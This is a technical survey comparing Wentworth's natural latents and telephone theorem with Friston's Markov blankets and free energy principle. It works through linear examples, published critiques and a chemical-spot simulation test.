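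The approximate case turned out to be much harder. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), by Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, describes how they tried to improve the proof's bound and found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours of work. The proof replaced the latent with one redrawn from a single observable and wrongly assumed that this roughly preserves redundancy. Lorell conceded the error in October 2025. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, he proved a similar claim with a different measure of error, but this did not establish the original theorem. The translation result was unaffected because it starts from the deterministic conditions.

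Lorell announced a new proof in *Redux* (2026), after about a month of work with language models and the proof checker Lean. It shows that for any X₁ and X₂ with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose three errors add up to at most 1,771 times the total for the best stochastic latent. In the discussion that followed, readers reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, and one reader proved a bound for any number of observables. Another result there shows that the best possible constant is at least 1.948.

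The theorem has now been proved, but its factor of 96 makes it weak in practice. A constant latent has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is all of I(X₁;X₂). The theorem's error bound is therefore better than a constant's error only if the stochastic errors add up to less than about 1 percent of the shared information. For the two batches of coin flips, the errors of the bias add up to one bit, so the bound is 96 bits, while the batches share only 3.9 bits.

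A reader also wanted a stricter version, in which the deterministic latent has to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one. The model Claude Opus 5 supplied a counterexample. Let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a copy that is wrong one time in ten. The stochastic latent reveals X₁ with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank. It mediates very slightly better than a constant, with a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits. Any deterministic latent that mediates better than a constant has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times as large, and the ratio grows without limit as the probability of revealing X₁ shrinks. The stochastic latent has the smaller error because it can mix two summaries at random, which a deterministic latent cannot do.

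### Why a blanket is usually not a natural latent

Mediation is the defining condition of a statistical blanket between X₁ and X₂, stated without a graph. Redundancy is the new requirement, and most physical boundaries fail it. For two separated chunks of gas, the complete history of the gas in between mediates, because influence from one chunk to the other must pass through it. But neither chunk reveals where the molecules in between were. Each chunk does reveal the pressure and temperature, which *Natural Latents* notes must be approximately a function of that history.

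The same failure occurs in the smaller example of the coin toss, the note of it and the copy of the note. The note is a blanket between the toss and the copy, but it isn't a deterministic natural latent, because 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it remain given either the toss or the copy alone. It also fails the stochastic condition, because once we know either the toss or the copy, seeing the other gives us another 0.21 bits of information about the note.

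Two regions can have many blankets between them, but a natural latent, if one exists, is a function of each of them. This removes the arbitrary choice of a sequence of layers, at least once the two regions are fixed. A natural latent must also meet a stronger condition than the deterministic constraint in the telephone theorem. X₁ and X₂ must be independent given the natural latent, whereas neighbouring layers can satisfy a deterministic constraint and still share a lot of other information.

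A boundary can be a natural latent only if its entire state can be determined from each side alone. A wall between two rooms would meet this condition if its only variable were the position of a switch, a light in each room showed that position, and nothing else linked the rooms. If the model also includes the positions of the wall's molecules, the wall is still a Markov blanket, but it is no longer a natural latent because the lights don't show those positions.

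## What a Markov blanket is in active inference

Friston (2013) argued in *Life as we know it* that any system that has a Markov blanket and keeps its form in a noisy environment will appear to infer the state of its surroundings and act on them. This claim is the free energy principle, and active inference is the account of perception and action built on it. Like the wall between two rooms, the boundaries in Friston's theory, such as cell membranes and sense organs, are generally not natural latents.

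### Four kinds of state

Friston starts with a system whose state z changes according to

dz/dt = f(z) + random noise

The function f, called the flow, is the average direction in which the system moves from each state. He sorts the variables in z into four groups and restricts which groups can influence which:

| Group | In a cell | Responds directly to |
|---|---|---|
| External states | the surroundings | external, sensory and active states |
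| Sensory states | the surface of the membrane | external, sensory and active states |
| Active states | the filaments beneath the membrane | sensory, active and internal states |
| Internal states | the contents of the cell | sensory, active and internal states |

The outside and inside influence each other only indirectly, and this influence can travel in a circle. A chemical in the surroundings may change the membrane, which changes the cell's contents. The contents then move the filaments, which change the surroundings.

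The system must also settle into a steady state, with a fixed probability density p(z) that gives the share of time it spends in each configuration. In this density, internal and external states have to be independent given the boundary:

p(external, internal | sensory, active) = p(external | sensory, active) × p(internal | sensory, active)

All four groups of states in this equation belong to the same moment, so it describes a synchronous blanket.

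In 2013 Friston thought such blankets were almost inevitable wherever forces have a short range, because distant parts of the system can't affect each other directly and whatever lies between them should form a blanket. He gave the surface of a cell as an example. He argued that a candle flame has no blanket because the gas streaming off it destroys any pattern of interactions at its surface almost at once.

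Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) extended the theory to every "thing" that differs statistically from other things, at scales from quantum mechanics upwards. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), a reply to critics, Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr made having a Markov blanket part of the definition of a thing. This definition protects the principle from counterexamples but leaves open whether cells and people count as things in this sense.

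*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) summarises a 2023 restatement by Friston and colleagues. It requires a steady-state density over the whole system, conditional independence of internal and external states given the blanket, and a smooth map between the expected internal state and the expected external state for each blanket state. This map turns a statement about independence into one about inference.

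### From a blanket to inference

A linear system with three variables is enough to show how the map works. Let y be the outside, b the boundary and x the inside. For simplicity, the boundary is a single variable instead of separate sensory and active ones. Each variable decays towards zero at rate 1, and neighbours push each other equally hard:

dy/dt = −y + 0.5b + noise

db/dt = −b + 0.5y + 0.5x + noise

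dx/dt = −x + 0.5b + noise

The noise has intensity 2, which would give each variable a variance of 1 on its own. The coefficients, with their signs reversed, form the coupling matrix (1, −0.5, 0; −0.5, 1, −0.5; 0, −0.5, 1). Because this matrix is symmetric and the noise is the same for every variable, the steady state is a Gaussian distribution whose inverse covariance matrix equals the coupling matrix. A zero in that inverse covariance matrix means that the two corresponding variables are independent given all the others, so the zero linking y and x makes b an exact blanket.

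Given b, both y and x are normally distributed with mean b/2 and variance 1. If b is 2, the most likely outside and inside states are both 1, so the map leaves the number unchanged. Someone who knew this could take the most likely internal state, 1, to stand for a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, which is exactly the distribution of the outside state given the boundary. This is the sense in which, according to the theory, internal states encode beliefs about external ones.

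The map doesn't always exist. For example, a boundary might register both light and sound while the inside responds only to light. Two boundary states that differ only in sound then lead to the same most likely internal state, even though they indicate different surroundings. The map can also exist without a blanket. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, showed that many linear systems have such a map whether or not their boundary screens off the inside from the outside.

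Variational free energy measures how good an encoding is. Let q(y) be any distribution over external states, which we can regard as a guess. Then

F = −ln p(b) + D(q(y) ‖ p(y | b))

The first term is the surprise of the boundary state, which is high when b is rare. The second is the information divergence between the guess q and the true distribution of the outside given b. Divergence is never negative, so F is at least as large as the surprise, and the two are equal only when the guess is exactly right. F is useful because statisticians can calculate it from the joint distribution of y and b without working out p(y | b), which is often intractable. Adjusting q to lower F is a standard method of approximate Bayesian inference.

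In the example with b = 2, a guess with variance 1 and mean m has a divergence of (m − 1)²/2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Guessing a mean of 2 instead of 1 therefore adds half a nat to F. The theory describes perception as changes in internal states that lower F by improving the guess. Action can also lower F by changing the boundary state, as when someone who feels cold moves closer to a fire.

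### What is supposed to minimise free energy

Friston's derivation starts from the steady state. Noise spreads the system out, so p(z) can stay fixed only if the flow carries the system back towards its more probable states. The flow also has a part, called solenoidal flow, that circles through equally probable states. The flow of internal and active states doesn't depend on external states, so averaging over the external states leaves it unchanged. It therefore climbs towards higher probability of the internal and boundary states alone. In 2013, Friston rewrote this climb as a descent on F, with the actual internal state encoding the guess.

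Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) proved in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that this step can fail. Some systems have the right pattern of influence and a true blanket, but no guess that depends only on the internal state satisfies the equations. In other systems such a guess exists, but it can be arbitrarily far from the true distribution of external states, so it can't count as good inference.

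Later versions, including the 2019 monograph, use the most likely internal state given the boundary instead of the actual one. Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples don't apply to this version, but point out that the most likely internal state is a function of the boundary. In the example, this state is b/2, so it provides the same information about the outside as b does, 0.29 bits. The actual internal state fluctuates around b/2 and provides only 0.085 bits. So it is unclear why the beliefs should belong to the inside rather than the boundary.

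A weaker version of the claim, which Aguilera and colleagues attribute to the 2020 reply, is that the inference happens only on average over many responses to the same boundary state. They object that this average can be a poor guide to what the system does. In the symmetric example, the most likely outside state is b/2, so it moves whenever b moves. But the average flow of y given b is −b/2 + b/2 = 0 for every b, which wrongly suggests that this state stays still. They also describe a two-variable system that spirals in towards a stable point while its average flow given the boundary points away from that point.

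### A boundary that fails to screen

These objections apply even if the boundary is a blanket. Another is that the pattern of influence in Friston's table doesn't guarantee one. Suppose the outside drives the boundary and the boundary drives the inside, each with strength 1, while the decay rates and noise stay the same:

dy/dt = −y + noise

db/dt = −b + y + noise

dx/dt = −x + b + noise

The outside can affect the inside only through b, so one might expect b to screen them off from each other. In the steady state, however, b has variance 3/2, and the covariances are 1/2 between y and b, 7/8 between b and x, and 1/4 between y and x. The covariance of outside and inside given the boundary's present state is therefore

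1/4 − (1/2 × 7/8)/(3/2) = −1/24

The reason is that we can't know b's past from its present value alone. Suppose we know b and find that x is unusually high. Since x responds to b with a delay, b was probably high a little earlier. Much of b's present value is then left over from that time, so there is less reason to think that y is high. This is the same "explaining away" that makes rain less likely when we know that the pavement is wet and learn that the sprinkler was on. But a high b in the past also suggests that y was high then, and because y changes slowly, it is more likely to be high now. Here, explaining away slightly outweighs y's persistence. If b decayed at rate √2 instead of 1, the two effects would cancel exactly, and b would be a blanket by coincidence.

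This is consistent with the theorem that every cut through a causal graph is a blanket, because that theorem applies to a graph with a separate variable for each moment. The cut in such a graph would contain the boundary's whole history.

The size of the failure depends on how the parts are connected:

| Arrangement | Covariance of outside and inside given b | Bits they share | Bits they share given b |
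|---|---|---|---|
| Outside drives boundary, boundary drives inside | −1/24 | 0.024 | 0.001 |
| Boundary drives both sides | 1/4 | 0.085 | 0.029 |
| Neighbours push each other equally, at strength 0.5 | 0 | 0.085 | 0 |

In the one-way chain, conditioning on b removes about 95 percent of the shared information, so b is nearly a Markov blanket. When b drives both sides, about a third of the information remains after conditioning, because both sides also depend on b's past values, which its present value doesn't fully determine.

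Biehl and colleagues showed more generally that neither the pattern of influence nor the conditional independence implies the other. One of their systems has four variables and the right pattern of influence but no blanket. In another, outside and inside influence each other directly, yet they are exactly independent given the boundary. The difference matters for reading Friston's papers, because the 2013 paper describes the blanket as a pattern of influence, while later ones define it by independence in the steady state.

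Aguilera and colleagues calculated how often linear systems with weak couplings meet both conditions. To second order in the coupling strengths, the independence fails when the same boundary variable drives both sides, unless several such contributions cancel. If all the couplings are symmetric, the boundary is an exact blanket, as in the last row of the table. The step to inference also requires no solenoidal coupling between the four groups, which in these systems means that any two groups must influence each other equally strongly. Living things rarely seem to meet this condition; light, for example, affects an eye far more than the eye affects the light.

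Biehl and colleagues found that, under the assumptions of one published version of the theory, sensory states can't directly influence internal states and active states can't directly influence external ones. The four groups then form a chain in the order external, sensory, active, internal, and it is hard to see why the sensory states should count as the organism's senses.

### Nonlinear systems

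One possible reply is that living things are neither linear nor close to equilibrium. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests two nonlinear systems. The first is a pair of coupled Lorenz systems, which are chaotic and have three variables each. Friston and colleagues had earlier found a blanket in this pair by approximating its steady state with a Gaussian. Aguilera and colleagues instead estimated the actual distribution from ten million simulated trajectories and found that the two interiors still shared information given the boundary.

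The second was a network of six spins, small enough for them to calculate its distribution exactly. With equal, symmetric couplings, the network reached equilibrium and had an exact blanket. With random, asymmetric couplings it didn't, and the further the network was from equilibrium, the more information its two sides tended to share across the boundary. This is awkward for the free energy principle, because living things have to stay far from equilibrium. But both systems had only six variables, so these results don't show what happens in large ones.

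### Large systems and approximate blankets

Defenders of the principle have conceded much of this mathematics. Friston, Da Costa and Parr stated in their 2020 reply that a blanket requires certain solenoidal couplings to vanish. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Sakthivadivel called the derivations by Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues largely correct but not fatal to the principle. He suggested reformulating it in terms of whole paths through time instead of momentary states.

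*Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (Heins and Da Costa, 2022) works out exactly when missing influences produce a blanket in a system with a Gaussian steady state. If no two variables have a solenoidal coupling, a blanket is guaranteed. Otherwise, the boundary is a blanket only if the terms cancel in certain sums, where each term is a solenoidal coupling times an entry of the inverse covariance matrix. In the one-way chain, every pair of variables has a solenoidal coupling, even the outside and inside, and the terms cancel only for special values such as the decay rate of √2.

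They also argued that this cancellation should be common in large systems. If both the solenoidal couplings and the statistical dependences are local, most entries in the sums are zero, and the nonzero entries of two random sparse lists rarely fall in the same place. This argument is convincing for a randomly chosen pair of variables in a large system, but less so for two variables on opposite sides of a thin boundary, whose nonzero entries are likely to overlap because both have the same boundary variables as neighbours. Given a cell's membrane, most of the cell's contents could be independent of most of the outside world, while variables just inside the membrane still depended strongly on those just outside. The one-way chain also shows that solenoidal couplings may not be local even when influences are.

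*Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) relaxed the requirement. Sakthivadivel added up the sums from the exact condition over all pairs of external and internal variables and called the total the blanket index. The index is zero for an exact blanket and small for a weak one. He argues that, among high-dimensional systems with many timescales and a certain initial sparsity, the proportion with a weak blanket approaches one as the number of variables grows.

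His physical argument is that the variables a system's existence depends on usually change slowly, while most of its exchanges with the environment are fast. A cell constantly swaps molecules with its surroundings, but these exchanges average out over longer periods. A weak blanket only has to screen off the variables that someone wants to measure, at a timescale where the fast exchanges no longer matter. This describes many objects reasonably well, but it is much easier to satisfy than the original condition, because the definition doesn't fix how small the index has to be and the researcher chooses the variables and the timescale.

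Sakthivadivel also sketches a more general argument that two distinguishable systems must have a blanket between them, because without one they would mix until their statistics were the same. The one-way chain is a counterexample if "blanket" means an exact blanket. Its outside has a variance of 1 and its inside has a variance of 15/8, so their statistics never become the same, even though the boundary between them isn't a blanket.

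*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), a survey by proponents, concluded that blankets are rare in small linear systems but ubiquitous in large ones, and that nearly all physical systems have them. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because the theorem in *Weak Markov Blankets* assumes some sparsity, and Heins and Da Costa left it to future work to check whether realistic models meet the locality conditions.

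### A test on chemical spots

More recent work has partly moved away from fixed boundaries at a single moment. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) notes that most of the literature assumes a blanket and specifies its location in advance. It presents algorithms that use the path-based formulation to find moving blankets. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) likewise defines the independence of inside and outside given the boundary's path over a time interval.

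In October 2026, Pearson published a direct test of the momentary version in a large nonlinear system. He simulated the Gray–Scott model, in which two chemicals react and diffuse across a surface. At suitable settings, the chemicals form spots that grow, compete for one of the chemicals, divide and die. The model has only short-range interactions, and the spots look like the kind of thing Friston's theory should describe.

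He measured the average concentration in each spot's core and in a ring just outside it, for about 96,000 observations of spots. Core and ring shared about 0.11 bits of information. When he conditioned on the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge, the shared information rose to 0.19 bits. This flow depends on the concentrations on both sides, so conditioning on it makes them more dependent on each other, which is another case of explaining away. Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge reduced the shared information, but only to 0.09 bits.

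He then conditioned on the flow and on summaries of a band around the spot, and measured the information the core shared with the region beyond the band. As a control, he did the same for discs of equal size in places with no spot. The average spot has a radius of about 21 pixels.

| Width of the band, in pixels | Bits shared, spots | Bits shared, empty discs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.313 |
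| 8 | 0.133 | 0.026 |
| 16 | 0.046 | −0.012 |
| 24 | 0.000 | −0.009 |

The small negative values are estimation noise. A band about as thick as the spot's radius is therefore a good approximate blanket, while the thin edge isn't. This fits the idea that approximate blankets are common in systems with local interactions. Thickening the boundary also helps in the one-way chain, where a second boundary variable reduces the leftover information from about 0.001 bits to 0.0001. But the empty discs also have blankets, and thinner ones, so having one doesn't distinguish a spot from any other patch of the surface.

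Pearson's test is limited because he used averages instead of the full concentrations, and because his model has no noise, whereas Friston's construction assumes it. Using averages can't create a dependence between core and ring, but it might leave out some of what the boundary transmits, so a fuller description of the boundary could screen the core from the ring better.

Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots, with the core's concentration encoding a guess about the ring. The free energy rose as a spot approached division and dropped when the spot divided. This regular pattern doesn't show that the spots inferred anything, because the guess contributed almost nothing to the free energy. The free energy was almost equal to the surprise of the chemical flow across the edge, which anyone could calculate the same way whether or not the spots made inferences.

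## The mathematics of the two uses compared

Wentworth's theorem and Friston's principle both concern the posterior distribution of what lies beyond a blanket, given the blanket's state. For Wentworth this is P(M_0 | M_n), the distribution over an object's possible states given a distant layer. For Friston it is p(external | blanket), the distribution over an organism's surroundings given its boundary. Wentworth's posterior is over what is inside the blanket and Friston's is over what is outside, but conditional independence is symmetric, so this difference does not affect the mathematics. Comparisons below without a cited source are new derivations from the two sets of definitions.

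### What each theory does with the posterior

Wentworth asks how much the posterior can still vary when the blanket is far away, while Friston asks whether something inside the blanket encodes the posterior. In the symmetric linear example, the posterior's mean and the most likely internal state are both b/2, so the internal state can serve as a label for the posterior.

This works only if any two boundary states with the same most likely internal state also lead to the same posterior. Lang's version of the telephone theorem places the same condition, property 2, on the function f_n, so the most likely internal state is one possible choice of f_n. Property 1, which requires the functions of successive layers to agree, has no counterpart in Friston's theory, which has only one layer.

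*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) goes beyond property 2 by requiring that different histories of the boundary lead to different most likely internal histories. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) concludes that a system needs more internal states than sensory states. Property 2 shows that weaker conditions are enough. Suppose an eye has a million noisy receptors and the only uncertain thing outside is whether a lamp is on. The posterior is then a single number, the probability that the lamp is on, and one internal variable could encode it. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right about small summaries, a system with a very large boundary could encode the posterior for distant things in a small number of internal variables.

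The telephone theorem also shows when the actual internal state, rather than the most likely one, would encode the posterior. Outside, boundary and inside form a Markov chain, so the inside has as much information about the outside as the boundary does only if some function of the internal state always equals some function of the boundary state, and their shared value determines the posterior. In the linear example, any internal state can occur with any boundary state, so only constant functions agree, and the inside has less information about the outside than the boundary does. In their path-based paper, Friston and colleagues consider "conservative" particles, which are large enough for random fluctuations to be negligible. The internal history of such a particle is always the most likely one, so it is a function of the boundary's history. The theorem's condition then holds exactly when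 boundary histories that give different posteriors also give different internal histories.

### One moment or a whole history

Friston's original blanket is synchronous. Wentworth's is time-unrolled, meaning that it contains the boundary's state at every moment.

Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) explain why this matters in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, a commentary published with the article by Bruineberg and colleagues. Papers on the free energy principle often draw what they call influence graphs, in which each node is a quantity that changes over time and an arrow means that one quantity can affect another's rate of change. These graphs usually have loops because, for example, a cell and its membrane affect each other. Bayesian networks have no loops, so Pearl's theorems about them don't apply to influence graphs. Giving every quantity a separate node for each moment unrolls an influence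 graph into an ordinary Bayesian network.

Pearl's test for reading independences off such a network is called d-separation. Consider two variables, a set of other variables whose values we know, and any path between the two, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The path is closed if it contains either of these:

- a variable we know, at which the arrows don't meet head to head (→ v → or ← v →)
- a variable at which two arrows meet head to head (→ v ←), when we know neither it nor anything downstream of it

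If every path is closed, the two variables are independent given what we know. The arrows from rain and the sprinkler meet head-to-head at wet pavement, so knowing that the pavement is wet opens a path between them.

Suppose that sensory and active states are separate, as in Friston's four-way partition, and that we know the full history of both. Each group at time t + 1 depends on the groups allowed to influence it at time t, plus independent noise. No arrow joins outside and inside directly, so every path between them passes through the boundary. Because we know the boundary states, a path can be open only if its arrows meet head to head at every boundary state on it. Two neighbouring states can't both be meeting points, because the arrow between them points away from one of them, so an open path would need a single boundary state with one arrow from the outside and another from the inside.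 No such state exists, because sensory states receive no arrows from the inside and active states receive none from the outside. The full history therefore screens off the inside from the outside, provided that the starting states of the inside and outside were independent given the boundary, or that we know those starting states too.

A single boundary variable driven by both sides is the kind of meeting point that this argument rules out. Suppose two people push on a door from opposite sides, each choosing independently how hard to push. If the door stayed still and the person outside was pushing hard, the person inside must have been too. The two forces are therefore dependent given a complete record of the door's movements.

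The linear examples give a surprising result when we replace the boundary's present value with its whole past:

| Arrangement | Bits outside and inside share, given the boundary now | Bits they share, given its whole past |
|---|---|---|
| Outside drives boundary, boundary drives inside | 0.001 | 0 |
| Boundary drives both sides | 0.029 | 0 |
| Neighbours push each other equally | 0 | 0.002 |

Only in the arrangement with an exact synchronous blanket does the boundary's history fail to screen off the inside from the outside. As with the door, the boundary's movements reveal something about the sum of the two pushes. According to the Kalman–Bucy filter, a standard formula for estimating hidden quantities from a noisy record, knowing the boundary's past reduces the variance of (y + x)/√2 from 1 to √24 − 4, or about 0.90, but leaves the variance of (y − x)/√2 at 1. Given that past, outside and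 inside therefore have a correlation of about −0.05.

Wentworth's cuts deal with this problem automatically. If we draw a line through the unrolled graph with the inside and active states on one side and the outside and sensory states on the other, every arrow that crosses it starts from a sensory or active state. The messages are therefore the histories of those two groups. The messages of any cut are likewise either inner variables with arrows going out or outer variables with arrows coming in. Variables that aren't messages can't directly affect the messages on the other side of the cut, which is the same restriction Friston places on influences on active and sensory states.

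When both sides drive a single boundary variable, the messages across any line between them also include the outside or the inside. For the same reason, if influence spreads by one cell per step, a wall one cell thick is not generally a blanket over time, but a wall two cells thick is.

Friston's later work also uses histories. In the simplified account, Friston and colleagues show that internal and external histories are independent given the starting states and the boundary's history. They derive this from the pattern of influence, without assuming a steady state. They summarise the required pattern by saying that the inside's flow does not depend on the outside, and vice versa. This summary is too weak on its own, because the third arrangement in the table satisfies it. Their calculation uses the stronger condition that no variable's flow depends on both the inside and the outside.

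### Memory and starting states

A synchronous blanket severely limits what an organism can know. By the data processing inequality, the inside can share no more information with the outside than the boundary contains at that moment. Virgo and colleagues give the example of someone who memorises a phone number from a piece of paper and then puts the paper in a box. If the number has seven random digits, the person's memory and the paper share about 23 bits, although the person's senses may no longer register any of them. The person's sensory history does include the moment of reading, so Virgo and colleagues suggest rebuilding the free energy principle on the sensorimotor history, because what people know depends on everything they have sensed.

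Their result requires knowing the starting states as well. They note that the influence of these states disappears over an infinite past if the system is ergodic, which here means that it eventually loses all trace of where it began. But perfectly conserved information is never lost. Suppose someone seals one glove from a pair in a box without looking at it and leaves the other on a table. The history of the box's walls is not enough to determine which glove is inside, but looking at the one on the table is. Wentworth's blanket avoids this problem because it includes the state of the box when it was closed.

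### Causal blankets

In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) construct a boundary from observations of an agent and its environment at successive moments, instead of starting with a physical one. The active part of their blanket is a summary of the agent's past. Two pasts have the same summary if they lead to the same prediction of the environment's next state, whatever the environment's own past. The sensory part summarises the environment's past in the same way, for predicting the agent. Rosas and colleagues prove that this pair always exists and is unique up to relabelling, even if the system has no steady state and its past still helps predict its future once its present is known.

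This closely resembles the construction of f_n in the telephone theorem, which groups the states of a layer that lead to the same posterior. However, a causal blanket preserves everything that helps to predict the next step, including details that noise will soon wipe out, whereas Wentworth wants a summary that helps to predict things far away.

A causal blanket always exists, but it doesn't always screen off the agent from the environment. If both register the same fresh coin toss at every step, neither one's past helps to predict the other's next state, so the causal blanket is empty even though the two share one bit per step. Rosas and colleagues prove that the blanket's history screens off the agent's history from the environment's if their next states are independent given the complete past. They interpret any leftover dependence as a sign that the system is poorly described as a loop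 of perception and action, though it may also come from observing the system too rarely.

The proof by Rosas and colleagues works for the causal blanket because the blanket's active part depends only on the agent's past and its sensory part depends only on the environment's past. A summary that mixed the two pasts could create a dependence, as the door does. Rosas and colleagues also note that their theory has no explicit link to probabilistic inference yet, so it provides a boundary without Friston's claim about what the inside encodes.

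### Blankets of blankets

The telephone theorem needs an endless sequence of blankets around one object, whereas Friston's claim about inference needs only one blanket. Friston also nests blankets, but across scales. In his 2019 monograph, he describes a solar system in terms of the surfaces of its planets, a planet in terms of what happens on its surface, and so on down through cities, people and cells. At each scale, only the surfaces of the smaller things matter to the other things around them.

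He turns this into a procedure for systems in which each variable directly affects only a few others. It uses the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each variable affects every variable's rate of change:

1. Choose a small group of strongly connected variables as the inside of a "particle". Find their blanket by Pearl's rule of parents, children and spouses.
2. Repeat this with the remaining variables until each one belongs to a particle.
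3. Discard the internal variables. Replace each particle's blanket variables with weighted sums, called modes, that grow or decay at definite rates.
4. Discard the modes that decay quickly, treating them as noise. The slow modes become the variables at the next scale, where the procedure starts again.

Step 1 doesn't guarantee a synchronous blanket because it applies Pearl's rule to an influence graph, but it guarantees a time-unrolled one if the noise terms are independent and the starting states are known. The blanket includes all the other parents of any variable that the inside drives, so the inside and the outside never drive the same boundary variable.

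Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2020), in *Parcels and particles*, applied the procedure to brain scans of one person, who was looking at moving or stationary dots:

| Level | Particles | Variables | Typical time constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | about 1 second |
| 2 | 57 | 296 | up to about 10 seconds |
| 3 | 5 | 32 | 5 to 10 seconds |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | about 10 seconds |

The time constant is roughly how long a disturbance takes to fade. At the second level the particles were about the size of recognised cortical areas, and at the third about the size of lobes. The slowing at higher levels is less informative, because the procedure discards fast modes at every step. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that these levels are slower by construction.

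The telephone theorem requires nested blankets that all surround the same object, as Wentworth's layers do. Friston's small blankets instead lie side by side and together make up a larger thing. Each level is still calculated from the one below, so the levels form a Markov chain and, by the data processing inequality, none has more information about anything than the level beneath it. But the telephone theorem describes the limit of infinitely many levels, so it isn't useful for a hierarchy that ends after four.

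The procedure also has the same problem as Wentworth's original theorem, because the result depends on which blankets one chooses. Friston says his way of forming particles is one of many, and that any system has many possible partitions.

### Slow modes and conserved quantities

Friston's slow modes resemble the nearly conserved quantities in the telephone theorem. The match is close in a linear system when the layers are successive moments. If a mode has time constant τ and noise keeps it in a steady state, its correlation with its own value after a time t is e^(−t/τ), so its present value provides −½ log₂(1 − e^(−2t/τ)) bits about that later value. A mode with a time constant of ten seconds provides about 0.10 bits about its value ten seconds later, whereas one with a time constant of one second provides about a billionth of a bit. Discarding the second mode therefore barely affects predictions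 that far ahead. This measure of information doesn't depend on the units of the variables, unlike the covariances in Wentworth's simulation.

*Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) extends the match beyond linear systems. It uses the information bottleneck to find the variables that best predict a system's future. These turn out to be the slowest eigenfunctions of the transfer operator, which describes how probabilities evolve over a time step. Suppose that the expected value of a function f at the next moment is always Λ times its present value, where f has mean zero. In a steady state, the average squared change in f between moments is then

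2(1 − Λ) × variance of f

As Λ approaches 1, the change goes to zero and f satisfies the deterministic constraint f(M_n) = f(M_{n+1}). A slow eigenfunction is therefore a nearly conserved quantity, and Λ measures how close it is to being conserved. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* adds that in some systems the eigenfunctions may stop being informative about the distant future, so even this match isn't universal.

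Friston's procedure is less general because it uses modes of the Jacobian, which describe only small disturbances around the current state. Suppose a variable obeys dx/dt = x − x³ + noise, where the noise has intensity 0.05. It spends nearly all its time close to −1 or +1. Small disturbances near either point fade with a time constant of 0.5, so a rule that discards anything lasting less than one unit of time would discard this variable. But Kramers' formula, a standard estimate, gives an average time of about 98,000 units before the variable crosses to the other side. The side it is on is therefore one bit of information that persists for a very long time, and the modes of the Jacobian don't capture it. Wentworth gave up on local linear approximations for a similar reason.

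The procedure can also discard a slow quantity because it is internal. Coffee in a vacuum flask stays hot for hours, while the flask's outer surface adjusts to changes in the room within minutes. The coffee's temperature would be an internal state, so the procedure would drop it before looking for slow modes, even though it helps predict the surface's temperature hours later. Friston assumes that internal states quickly settle to the values expected given the blanket, but the coffee's temperature settles slowly.

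Decaying slowly in time is also different from surviving across space, as the energy of the sealed gas shows. A flash of light, by contrast, may last only a moment but carry information across light years. For layers in space, the relevant modes are those that fade slowly from one layer to the next, such as the magnetisation in Gordon and colleagues' Ising cylinder. According to *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, most renormalization methods need a rule, chosen in advance, for ordering the modes. Friston orders them by decay rate, which gives roughly the ranking Wentworth needs for predicting the system's own future, but may not give the ranking he needs for predicting something elsewhere.

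### Which results transfer

The telephone theorem requires only a Markov chain, so it applies to any nested boundaries around an organism if their histories form one. It can also apply to synchronous blankets. Suppose that in an infinite line of variables, each decays at rate 1 and drives its two neighbours with strength 0.4, with equal and independent noise. Because the couplings are symmetric, each variable is a synchronous blanket between those on its left and those on its right. The correlation between two variables n places apart is 0.5ⁿ, so neighbours share 0.21 bits, variables five places apart share 0.0007 bits, and variables ten places apart share less than a millionth of a bit. The theorem holds in this system, but the shared information falls to zero as the distance grows.

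The free energy formula can also help with the calculation that Wentworth wanted to avoid. It holds for any joint distribution, so someone could start with a guess for P(M_0 | M_n) and improve it by lowering F, without averaging over every possible state of the object. This would give an approximate f_n but wouldn't identify a conserved quantity. F alone also isn't enough to judge how good the guess is, because the surprise of the layer is usually unknown.

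Friston's claim that internal states descend a free energy gradient doesn't carry over to the natural abstraction hypothesis. The claim describes how the states inside one blanket change over time, whereas n in the telephone theorem only counts layers, which may all exist at once. In its original form, the claim also relies on a steady state. A toaster that someone has just switched on is not in a steady state, but the histories of the air around it still form blankets.

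Both theories rely on sparse coupling, the absence of most direct influences, but it guarantees a blanket only in an unrolled graph.

The four-way partition is also stricter than a cut, because each variable keeps the same role at all times. Friston acknowledges that this is a problem for a candle flame, whose molecules are constantly replaced. A cut through the unrolled graph can pass through different molecules at each moment, so the flame can have a blanket in Wentworth's sense. But the cut doesn't provide the fixed set of internal variables that Friston's account of inference uses.

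| Result or assumption | Does it carry over? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone theorem | Yes, to nested boundaries that form a Markov chain | Derived |
| Equal information requires a deterministic constraint | Yes; it shows when the actual inside encodes the posterior | Derived |
| Free energy formula | Yes, as a way to approximate P(M_0 \| M_n) | Derived |
| Descent on free energy | No; the sequence of layers has no dynamics of its own | Derived |
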